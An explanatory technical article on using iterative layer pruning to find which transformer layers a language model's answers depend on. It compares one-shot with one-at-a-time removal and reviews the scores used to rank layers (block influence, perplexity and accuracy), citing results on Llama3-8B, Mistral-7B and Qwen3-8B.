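# Iterative layer pruning as a way to find which layers a language model needs for its answers

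## What removing a layer does and what it can show

Iterative layer pruning is a way to find which layers of a trained language model its answers depend on. A researcher removes one layer, tests the model again, removes another, and continues until the model can no longer answer a fixed set of questions. The order in which the layers are removed and the point at which the answers fail are evidence of where in the model the needed computation takes place. The method comes from model compression, where engineers usually score every layer once and delete the lowest-scoring ones together to reduce the computation needed to run a model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the step-by-step version for diagnosis in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They pruned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that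 accuracy on multiple-choice questions holds for a while and then drops abruptly.

### The residual stream, with and without a layer

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chat models. They split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama3-8B, a Meta model that many pruning studies use, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. "Layer" here means both parts together.

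A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it, so each token has a running sum that grows from layer to layer. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. If h_(l-1) is the state that enters layer l, and f_l is everything the layer computes from it, then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

After the last layer, the model normalises the state and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Removing layer l means leaving out its update:

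h_l = h_(l-1)

When a layer is removed, the next layer still receives a vector of the right length, in the same coordinates and with all earlier updates in it, so the model runs without retraining.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reported the surprising result that a network can still run well after losing a layer. The experiments used image classifiers, a year before the first transformer. Veit et al. deleted single modules from a trained residual network with 54 of them, and single layers from VGG, an older type of network in which each layer feeds only the next. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a module from the residual network hardly changed its accuracy, unless the module was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. They explain the difference by the number of paths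 a signal can take. In a residual network, a signal can go through each module or around it, so n modules give 2^n paths, and deleting one module leaves half of them. VGG has a single path, which any deletion breaks. With ten modules deleted from the residual network, 2^44 paths remained and the error rate stayed around 0.2.

The path count explains why something usable survives. It is less helpful on what happens to the layers above the gap, which now work on states that training never gave them. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write this out for two layers, i and then j. If the state h enters, the pair produces

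h + f_i(h) + f_j(h + f_i(h))

and without layer i the result is only h + f_j(h). The difference between the two is

f_i(h) + [f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)]

Removing layer i therefore removes its own update and also the bracket, the part of layer j's update that depended on layer i having acted. If the bracket were zero, the two layers would be independent refinements. Kim and Lim measured the bracket for neighbouring layers in seven open models. The ratio of its length to that of layer j's actual update averaged between 0.30 and 0.43 at or near the start of training, depending on the model, and between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end. These ratios are not shares of the update, since the parts of an update can partly cancel. They also subtracted such joint components, for groups of two to six layers, from the running model. In all 35 comparisons, this damaged the model's predictions more than subtracting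 a random vector of the same length did. Trained layers therefore depend on one another, and more than untrained layers do.

The effect of skipping layers also depends on where the model normalises. Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, randomly skipped layers during training. Models that normalise the input of each part of a layer, as most current ones do, lost little performance, while models that normalise after adding the part's output to its input lost a lot, and their training diverged at a higher learning rate.

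### Accuracy, perplexity and collapse

Whether a pruned model still works depends on how it is measured. One common measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Random guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 50% with two, so a model that falls from 80% to 40% on four-option questions keeps half of its raw accuracy but only 27% of its accuracy above chance. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore subtract the chance score before comparing a model with and without a layer, and they advise against the comparison when the intact model does not beat guessing. Percentages of retained accuracy also mislead near chance, where large swings reflect sampling noise, as *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) points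 out.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Removing a layer can change a model's accuracy while barely affecting its perplexity, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and the best wrong option 0.35, and the removal swaps the two. The answer is now wrong, but the loss at that token has grown by only 0.13, which raises perplexity over a hundred-token text by about 0.1%. Suppose instead that the removal cuts the probabilities of every correct token and its closest rivals to a quarter of their previous values and spreads the rest thinly over the vocabulary. Perplexity quadruples,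 but every multiple-choice answer stays the same. Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to any question, while accuracy depends on which of a few logits is the highest.

Collapse here means an abrupt fall in accuracy towards chance after a small further removal, unlike the slow decline that Veit and colleagues saw as they deleted more and more modules at random. Whether collapse occurs depends on both the model and the question set. Shi and colleagues found that Llama3-8B without layers 17 and 18 scored 37.62% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, but 77.09% on PIQA, which asks two-option questions about everyday physical tasks.

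### From compression to evidence about depth

Early work removed layers from transformers to make them more efficient. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped layers at random during training so that users could later extract a shallower model of any depth. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, dropped the top layers of BERT and similar text encoders without needing special training. This cut the models' size by 40% while keeping up to 98.2% of their performance, which also raised the question of what the top layers had been doing.

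In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model. Without any fine-tuning, the models kept 72–95% of their top predictions. Most of the damage came from changing layers near the start or end of the model. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the researchers regard it as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one.

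Lad and colleagues used this pattern, together with measurements of attention and single neurons, to propose four stages. In the earliest layers, which they call detokenization, attention goes mostly to the few preceding tokens and joins pieces of words and names into units. During the next stage, feature engineering, the state gains information about meaning, but provisional predictions are still vague. A simple classifier can best tell whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences by using the state from the middle layers. Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear and the range of likely next tokens narrows. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them and eliminate remaining candidates. They offer these stages as a hypothesis about average behavior.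 The boundaries are approximate, one layer can take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow other routes.

Middle layers can even work without running in order. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes an experiment that ran the middle layers in parallel on the same early state and averaged their results. Performance declined gently on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, perhaps because these depend most on using the result of one step in another.

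Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked why Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little loss on a broad knowledge test, though not on maths, when interpretability research kept finding mechanisms that span many layers. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the update of every later layer changed. The later updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second, although the effect on the model's output was about the same. When they skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, it barely affected later tokens. They interpret this to mean that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute results for later use. The main measurements come from only ten maths problems,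 but they report supporting results on other Llama and Qwen models.

Later findings disagree about where the dispensable layers are. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports how damage at different depths affects symptoms such as invented words and unclear meaning. Earlier layers were more necessary on average, and lesions beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, which includes a model that generates text by diffusion rather than strictly from left to right, reports that the skipping algorithm mostly chose layers in the first 40–60% of the depth. Findings about one kind of model or damage may well not apply to another.

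### What a removal is evidence for

Four claims are easy to confuse when discussing these experiments, and each needs its own evidence: that a layer changes the state a lot, that the intact model uses the layer, that the model cannot produce the answer without it, and that the remaining layers are enough to produce it.

How much a layer changes the state is the easiest effect to measure, since it only requires comparing the layer's input with its output, but it is a poor guide to the effects of removing the layer. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, barely changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it. Yet when Hinostroza and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 66% on average over ten datasets, and fell to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, because later layers had amplified a small change. Similar states do not guarantee similar answers either.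 When Shi and colleagues removed half the layers of Llama3-8B, its final state on ARC-Challenge still resembled the state at layer 24 of the intact model, although accuracy had collapsed.

Showing that the intact model uses a layer requires tracing the layer's contribution into later computation. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this by skipping the layer only while the model processes the prompt, then restoring it. If the generated text then involves different computations, later steps must have drawn on what the layer added while the prompt was being processed.

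A model can use a layer without needing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention sublayer with that sublayer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention sublayer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss. The effect of the ablation therefore understated how much the model had been using the first sublayer.

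Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything new switches on in such cases. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, varying the signal of one or two crucial neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later units (single neurons or directions in the weights) that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those also oppose the signal in normal operation. Removing the signal reduces this opposition, which looks like repair. Under either explanation, a harmless removal is weak evidence that a layer did nothing.

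When removing a layer harms a model's answers, the damage may come from later layers handling unusual input badly rather than from the loss of a step the answers required. Ahmad and colleagues describe setting a component to zero as a dose of uncontrolled strength, which may push the model outside the range of states it normally works in. They measured only single units, but removing a layer zeroes thousands at once.

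Tests that remove one layer at a time cannot show whether the layers left after removing several are sufficient. Shi and colleagues found that Llama3-8B scored 65.04% on HellaSwag without layer 18, 71.92% without layer 19, and 50.95% without both. Which layers are removed can matter as much as how many. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, the diffusion model kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy with eight layers skipped if the algorithm avoided skipping consecutive layers, and 40% if it did not.

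Iterative pruning bears most directly on this last claim, but a success shows more than a failure. If a pruned model still answers the test questions, its remaining layers are enough for those questions, but if it fails, a different set of the same size might have passed. There are 10,518,300 ways to remove eight layers from a model with 32, and a single removal sequence tests only one of them.

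## Choosing between removing layers together and one at a time

Nobody can test ten million sets of layers, so a pruning study needs a rule for picking which ones to remove. One-shot pruning picks them all from a single round of scores:

1. Score every layer of the intact model on a calibration set, which is a collection of texts or questions. One way is to skip a layer, note how far accuracy falls, put the layer back and move on to the next.
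2. Rank the layers by score.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring layers together, as many as the target size requires.
4. Test the smaller model, often after fine-tuning it.

Iterative pruning starts with the same round of scores but acts only on the lowest one:

1. Score every layer that the model still has.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring layer and leave it out.
3. Test the model again and record the result.
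4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the answers fail or the model reaches a chosen size.

Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy, because each step takes the cheapest removal on offer and never looks ahead.

A one-shot ranking can also produce a curve of accuracy against depth, if the researcher removes layers in the ranked order and tests after each one. One-shot pruning sets that order before removing any layers, but iterative pruning re-scores the remaining layers after each removal, so its choice of the fifth layer depends on which four are already missing.

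### What each procedure is for

An engineer who prunes a model wants a small model that works well, however its layers were removed, and usually retrains it. With retraining, the better procedure depends on how much the engineer removes. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) reports that one-shot pruning did consistently better at pruning rates below 80%, and that iterative pruning did better for transformers and at higher rates.

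Much of the benefit of pruning gradually comes from retraining between steps. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, removed individual weights, not layers, from Llama-2-7B and trained a small set of corrections to make up for the loss. When they removed half of the weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about the same whether they did it in one step (6.54) or gradually (6.66). When they removed 90%, perplexity was 34.17 in one step and 20.98 gradually, but gradual removal without the corrections raised it to 463. Re-scoring the weights between steps did not help without training, so results like these are weak evidence about a procedure that never trains.

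The purpose of diagnosis is to find which layers the original model needs. Retraining would interfere with this, because the remaining layers could learn to do what a missing layer did, and the test would then describe a different model. Shi and colleagues, who call their procedure an "analytical probe", don't change the weights during removal and fine-tune only in separate tests. They object that removing a whole group of layers at once mixes up the effects of layers from different parts of the model. When layers are removed one at a time, a researcher can see after which removal the answers fail.

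*Prune&Comp* (2025), a paper on compression, points out that if the weights are left alone, every removal damages the model and so makes the remaining layers harder to judge. The paper's method compensates for the lost magnitude after each removal. In a diagnostic study, the researcher would then have to separate the effects of the compensation from those of the removal. Without compensation, a layer's score at step eight measures its role in a model that has lost seven other layers, which may differ from its role in the intact model.

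### Two layers that back each other up

An invented example shows why scores from the intact model can mislead. A model chooses between a right and a wrong option. The lead is the right option's logit minus the wrong option's, and the model answers correctly when the lead is positive. Before the last three layers, the lead is −2. Layer A adds 5, which brings it to 3. Layer B raises the lead to 3 if it is lower and otherwise does nothing. Layer C always adds 1.

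| Layers removed | Final lead |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | −1 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |

Suppose a researcher wants to remove two of the three layers. Removing A or B alone does no damage, and removing C alone does 1 unit of damage, so one-shot pruning removes A and B, and the model's answer is wrong. Iterative pruning removes A (or B, since they tie) and then tests the other two again. With A gone, removing B would do 5 units of damage and removing C would still do 1, so iterative pruning removes C and the answer stays right.

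The jump in B's score from 0 to 5 is the kind of result a diagnostic study is meant to find, because it shows that A and B do the same job. Someone who saw only the final set of removed layers, A and C, might conclude that A is useless, when the model needs either A or B and breaking the tie differently would have removed B instead. The procedure also affects when the answer breaks, which is at the second removal in the one-shot order and at the third in the iterative order.

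When Shi and colleagues removed either layer 18 or layer 19 from Llama3-8B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed above 81%, but it fell to 66% when they removed both. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) measures such effects more broadly, as the gap between the increase in loss from removing groups of layers together and the sum of the increases from removing each group separately. In Qwen3-1.7B, this gap was 21% of the total increase in loss with two groups removed and 50% with six. Apart from a few groups that the model could not do without, removing two groups together usually did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, especially when the groups were neighbours.

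Iterative pruning can miss layers that are harmless to remove only as a group. Suppose one layer writes an error into the residual stream and a later layer always subtracts it. Removing either layer alone does harm, so both get high scores and a greedy search keeps them, even though removing both would do no harm. Hinostroza and colleagues call their iterative procedure suboptimal for this kind of reason. They say that finding the best set would require a search that can backtrack and consider removals that look bad at first.

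Shi and colleagues handle this problem by restarting. If one removal lowers accuracy on the calibration set by more than a fixed threshold, their pseudocode abandons the run and continues from a model with the same number of layers removed, all chosen together. On Llama3-8B, they first removed layers 24, 23, 22, 21, 19, 20 and 18, in that order. Their list for eight removals restores layers 18, 19 and 20 and removes layers 25 to 28. Their published sequence therefore mixes the two procedures, and differences between the results for seven and eight removals can't be attributed to removing a single layer.

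### How many models each procedure tests

If scoring a layer means running the model without it, one-shot scoring of a 32-layer model tests 32 pruned models. Removing eight layers one at a time takes 32 tests in the first round, 31 in the second and so on:

32 + 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 = 228

Removing k of N layers one at a time takes kN − k(k−1)/2 tests. For the eight-layer search, that is about seven times the one-shot number, but the model gets shorter with each removal, so later tests run fewer layers. In total, the eight-layer search runs about 6.4 times as many layers as one-shot scoring, and a seven-layer search about 5.8 times as many. The seven-layer figure agrees well with measured times. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven layers from Llama3-8B in 551 seconds with one-shot pruning and 3,223 seconds with iterative pruning, a ratio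 of 5.8.

The running time depends on the calibration set. Hinostroza and colleagues took an average of 4.6 hours on one graphics processor to remove a quarter of Llama3-8B's layers iteratively, using a score based on accuracy. They estimate that removing half the layers of the 70-billion-parameter version would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two faster processors. That model has 80 layers, so the search would involve testing 2,420 pruned models.

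Some scores take much less computation. The cosine score compares a layer's input with its output, and one run of the model over the calibration set is enough to compute it for every layer. Removing eight layers iteratively then takes eight runs instead of the one needed to remove them together, and Hinostroza and colleagues needed less than nine minutes on average. With a score like this, computing time is hardly a reason to avoid re-scoring.

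### How scores change during removal

Hinostroza and colleagues tracked the scores of all layers in Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model, while removing eight of them. A layer's score is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses without that layer, so a negative score means the model does better without it. They used several calibration sets, including MathInstruct, a collection of maths problems with solutions. They measured accuracy on this set as the share of examples whose last token the model predicted correctly, and predicting that token is much easier than solving the problem.

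One-shot pruning removed layers 16, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28 and 29 and left the model with an accuracy of 0.22. Iterative pruning removed a different set and left it with an accuracy of 0.44. Both figures come from the data used to choose which layers to remove. This favours iterative pruning, which re-evaluates the model on those examples at every step.

Layer 23 explains part of the difference. Removing it from the intact model improved the MathInstruct score by about 25%. Several other layers also had negative scores at the start, but their scores rose to zero or above after layer 23 was removed. They had apparently hurt performance only in combination with layer 23. One-shot pruning doesn't recompute the scores after each removal, so it removes all the layers with negative scores first, although much of the expected improvement may be the same improvement counted several times.

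Layer 31 changed in the other direction, becoming less important once layer 23 was removed. Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that layer 31 had been correcting damage from layer 23 and had less to correct afterwards. Layer 17 was moderately important at first and became highly important after later layers were removed. One-shot pruning did not remove layer 17, so this increase cannot explain the accuracy of 0.22, but it shows that a layer's initial ranking may change as other layers are removed.

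The size of these changes varied with the data. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, no layer had a negative score at the start, and the scores stayed fairly stable over the first few removals.

Cosine scores change much less. Removing a layer does not affect the input of any earlier layer, so earlier scores stay the same. Later scores can change, and in these experiments they only rose, usually by a little. After layer 27 was removed, for example, layer 28 scored high enough that it was not removed later. Accuracy scores can change for both earlier and later layers, because the model's answer depends on all the layers and removing one can make others more important.

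### The same comparison on eight question sets

Hinostroza and colleagues also removed eight layers from Llama3-8B for each of eight multiple-choice question sets. They chose the layers using each set's training questions and measured accuracy on its test questions, without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentages for both scores and both procedures, with column averages in the bottom row.

| Question set | Intact | Accuracy score, together | Accuracy score, one at a time | Cosine score, together | Cosine score, one at a time |
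|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| PIQA | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 72.9 |
| WinoGrande | 73.6 | 66.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| MMLU | 65.1 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
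| Mean | 70.0 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 59.5 |

With the accuracy score, removing layers one at a time gains almost seven points on average over removing them together. More than half of this gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. One-shot pruning lowered the model's BoolQ accuracy to 52.2%, close to random guessing, while the iteratively pruned model scored slightly above the intact one. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, the gap was about ten points.

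One-shot pruning scored three points higher than iterative pruning on HellaSwag, and less than one point higher on OpenBookQA and PIQA. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that differences between the training and test questions may explain this. Iterative pruning is also a greedy search, so it is not guaranteed to find the better set of layers to remove, even for the questions used to guide it.

With the cosine score, the two means differ by only 0.4 points. One-shot pruning is ahead on six of the eight sets, but iterative pruning does nine points better on MMLU. Two earlier studies from 2024, *What Matters in Transformers* by He and colleagues and *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* by Lu and colleagues, had found that one-shot pruning could match or beat iterative pruning. *What Matters in Transformers* used cosine scores, so its result fits this pattern.

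### Seven ways of searching

Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the extra effort. They point out that pruning papers often introduce a new score and a new search method together, so readers can't tell which one produced the improvement. To separate the two, they tested seven search methods with the same score and data, removing seven or nine layers from Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

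Two of the methods were one-shot and iterative pruning. Beam search extended iterative pruning by keeping the five best partial sets at each step, so it could recover from an early mistake. A genetic algorithm combined and mutated sets of layers over ten generations, and Bayesian optimisation ran 200 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next. Of the last two methods, one treated the choice of layers as a binary optimisation problem, and the other, a fast method, repeatedly revised a chosen set.

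They ran every experiment twice, with different calibration. One version scored layers by perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text. The other used a "task likelihood margin", based on how likely the model finds the correct answer compared with the alternatives, on a collection of common-sense questions. Both used 64 examples. Their comparison of search times reports accuracy from the second version. On Llama3-8B with seven layers removed, one-shot pruning reached 57.99%, iterative pruning 60.69%, and Bayesian optimisation, the best of the seven methods, 60.90%. Beam search took more than four times as long as iterative pruning and did slightly worse.

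The next table compares one-shot and iterative pruning under both versions. Each figure is the average accuracy in percent across six question sets, without fine-tuning.

| Model | Layers removed | Questions, together | Questions, one at a time | Web text, together | Web text, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 9 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
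| Llama3.1-8B | 7 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9 | 56.3 | 56.6 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 55.4 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 53.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 54.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that complicated searches offer only marginal gains over one-shot pruning. The web-text columns fit this conclusion, with iterative pruning ahead by an average of 0.1 points and behind in four of six cases. The columns for common-sense questions fit it less well, because iterative pruning does better in five of six cases and gains 2.6 points on average. The exception is Llama3.1-8B at seven layers, where it does worse.

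The largest gains from iterative over one-shot pruning are on Qwen3-8B, at 5.6 points with seven layers removed and 6.8 with nine. Guessing would score about 37.5% on this mix of two-option and four-option questions, so with nine layers removed, the one-shot model is about 16 points above chance and the iterative one about 23. According to the paper's summary, the choice of search method moved average accuracy by up to 7.5 points, at least as much as the choice of calibration did.

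A better search can fail to give better answers because the score it optimizes is sometimes a poor guide. Iterative pruning optimized perplexity on C4, a set of web text, and achieved a lower value than one-shot pruning in all six cases. The improvement did not always carry over even to other text. With nine layers removed from Llama3.1-8B, perplexity was lower with iterative pruning than with one-shot pruning on C4 (21.7 against 22.7), but higher on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels (93 against 41).

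### Where the two sets of results meet

The results in the papers by Hinostroza and by Kim differ less than their conclusions do. Both papers tested Llama3-8B and, leaving BoolQ aside, they share five question sets. On these five, Hinostroza and colleagues gained 2.7 points from removing eight layers one at a time using the accuracy score. Kim and colleagues gained 2.3 points at both seven and nine layers using the likelihood margin.

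The two studies still disagree mostly about BoolQ, where the gain was 32 points in one and, on the same model, 5 points or less in the other. Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers for BoolQ using BoolQ's own training questions, while Kim's group used one mixed collection for everything. The studies also used different scores. Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, while a likelihood margin can show that an answer has become less secure before it turns wrong. In the example with layers A, B and C, an accuracy score would rate all three single removals as harmless, including that of C. Perhaps one-shot pruning with an accuracy score does so badly on BoolQ because accuracy is too coarse a measure for ranking layers.

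An experiment could settle this by running both procedures on the same model with each score and each calibration set, eight combinations in all, and repeating each combination with several random samples of questions. If the gap on BoolQ appears only with the accuracy score, the score is the cause, and if it appears only with BoolQ's own training questions, the calibration set is the cause. The repetition is needed because Kim and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of their differences of one or two points may be due to which 64 examples happened to be sampled.

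Methods with similar accuracy can remove very different layers. Kim's group compared the removed sets using the Jaccard index, the number of layers that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. With the likelihood margin, the average over all pairs of methods was 0.51, which for sets of seven layers means that two methods typically agreed on four or five. On Qwen3-8B with web text it was 0.36, and no layer was in all seven sets. An engineer can ignore this if the pruned models work equally well, but a researcher who wants to know which layers the answers need would draw a different conclusion from each set and couldn't use the accuracy figures to choose between them.

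Iterative pruning can be preferable for diagnosis even where it gains little accuracy, because it records how the scores change as layers are removed. These changes explain why removing one set of layers works and removing another does not. The first round of scores also gives the one-shot ranking, so testing the one-shot set takes only one more evaluation, for a total of 229 when removing eight of 32 layers. If the one-shot model fails and the iteratively pruned one passes, some of the layers must depend on one another, and the scores from later rounds can help identify them.

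## Choosing the score that picks the next layer

Iterative pruning removes the layer with the lowest score, so the choice of score determines which sets of layers a researcher tests. Four kinds of score are common. Block influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. The other three require running the model without the layer, and they measure how much the model's output changes, its perplexity rises or its accuracy falls.

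### Block influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced block influence to find layers that an engineer could delete. If x_t is the vector of token t as it enters a layer, and y_t is the vector of the same token as it leaves, then

BI = 1 − average over t of [ x_t · y_t / (‖x_t‖ ‖y_t‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that leaves every direction unchanged has a block influence of 0. The cosine score that Hinostroza and colleagues tested is the same measure. Shi and colleagues sum over the tokens instead of averaging, which does not affect the ranking, and count negative similarities as zero. They compute the score on 256 questions from ARC-Challenge.

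Block influence depends on the length of the incoming vector as well as on what the layer adds. An update of length 1, at right angles to the incoming vector, gives a block influence of about 0.005 if that vector has length 10 and about 0.00005 if it has length 100. Vectors in the residual stream generally grow longer with depth, so later layers tend to score low even when their updates are as large as those of earlier layers.

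Men and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that deeper layers are redundant, but the last layer was an exception. Deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention part raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this feed-forward part belongs to the step that turns the final state into a prediction.

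Their evidence for the score is that removing layers with higher block influence tended to raise perplexity more. Choosing layers by block influence also worked better than removing the earliest or latest layers first, and somewhat better than choosing them by the length of each layer's update relative to the length of its output. A good average score could still hide a large loss on one task. Removing about 27% of Llama2-7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but lowered its score on XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles, from 19.4 to 0.7.

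### Three scores that require running the model without the layer

An output-change score measures how much the model's predictions change when a layer is removed. Hinostroza and colleagues tested versions based on the cosine similarity, norm and divergence of the outputs, and the pruning method FinerCut also uses a divergence. None of these scores requires an answer key. However, a removal that corrects a wrong answer can change the output as much as one that spoils a right answer, and both layers would then be equally protected from pruning.

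In *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated runs by applying an output matrix to the state before and after each layer and comparing the two provisional predictions. One of their scores is the average size of the change in a statistic such as entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Another is the share of questions on which the statistic moves in the desired direction. They recommend multiple-choice questions because entropy over a few options is easier to interpret than entropy over the 128,256 tokens in Llama3-8B's vocabulary. Entropy can still miss a decisive layer. For example, if the wrong option has a 90% probability and the right one 10%, and a layer swaps them, entropy doesn't change. Tracking the probability of the right option avoids this problem but still doesn't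 account for what later layers do with the change.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *SLEB*, score layer j by the average loss of the model without it on a text w_1, …, w_K:

score_j = −(1/K) × sum over k of log p_(−j)(w_k | w_1, …, w_(k−1))

Here p_(−j) is the probability that the model assigns without layer j. Perplexity increases with this average, so both give the same ranking. Song and colleagues had first tried the cosine score on two of Meta's older open OPT models, and perplexity rose sharply. They attribute this to small changes in early layers that grow as they pass through later ones. Their final method re-scores the layers after each removal, using 128 samples of Wikipedia text. It removed mostly earlier layers from OPT-13B but middle and later ones from Llama2-13B, so the tendency to remove late layers doesn't hold for every model and score.

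Jo and colleagues argue that perplexity is a poor guide for reasoning tasks, which require a choice between competing answers. Two comparisons on Llama3-8B support this. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 64 on Wikipedia text after removing nine layers with SLEB, and about 2,550 after removing nine with ShortGPT. Some of this gap may come from the procedure, since SLEB re-scores the layers after each removal and ShortGPT removes all its layers at once. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight layers iteratively with each score and tested the model on questions, it averaged 54.9% with the perplexity score and 59.5% with block influence. MMLU was an exception, where the model got 59.0% with the perplexity score and 44.1% with block influence.

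The accuracy score measures the loss on the questions themselves. Hinostroza and colleagues define it for layer l as

R_l = 1 − max(A_(−l) − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

where A is the accuracy of the full model, A_(−l) is its accuracy without the layer, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, and 69% without some layer. It keeps 44 of its 55 points above chance, so the layer scores 0.2. All removals that bring accuracy down to chance or below score 1.

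If the full model is only as accurate as random guessing, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The score is also unreliable just above that level. For a model at 27% on four-option questions, a random rise to 29% gives a score of −1. Shi and colleagues found that Llama2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag was at random levels before any pruning. Block influence can still rank the layers in such a case, but the ranking doesn't show which layers the model needs to answer correctly, because the model is no more accurate than guessing.

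The next table compares the four scores as ways to iteratively remove a quarter of Llama3-8B's layers, with results from Hinostroza and colleagues. N is the number of layers still in the model and T is the number of calibration texts. The times are averages over four calibration sets, and the accuracies over the same eight question sets as before. The intact model's average accuracy on those question sets is 70.0%.

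| Score | Runs per round | Needs an answer key | Time | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block influence | T | No | 9 minutes | 59.5% |
| Output change | (N + 1) × T | No | 4.8 hours | 57.4–59.5% |
| Perplexity | N × T | No | 4.6 hours | 54.9% |
| Accuracy | N × T | Yes | 4.6 hours | 67.5% |

The output-change score needs one extra run, with the full model, to produce the outputs for comparison. The perplexity score takes as long as the accuracy score and performs worst, so there is little reason to use it for question answering when an answer key exists.

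### An indispensable layer with almost no block influence

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that block influence can give its lowest score to a layer the model needs for every answer. For any calibration set of distinct, labelled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and has one layer with a block influence of exactly ε, the lowest of all its layers. Without that layer, the model gets every input wrong.

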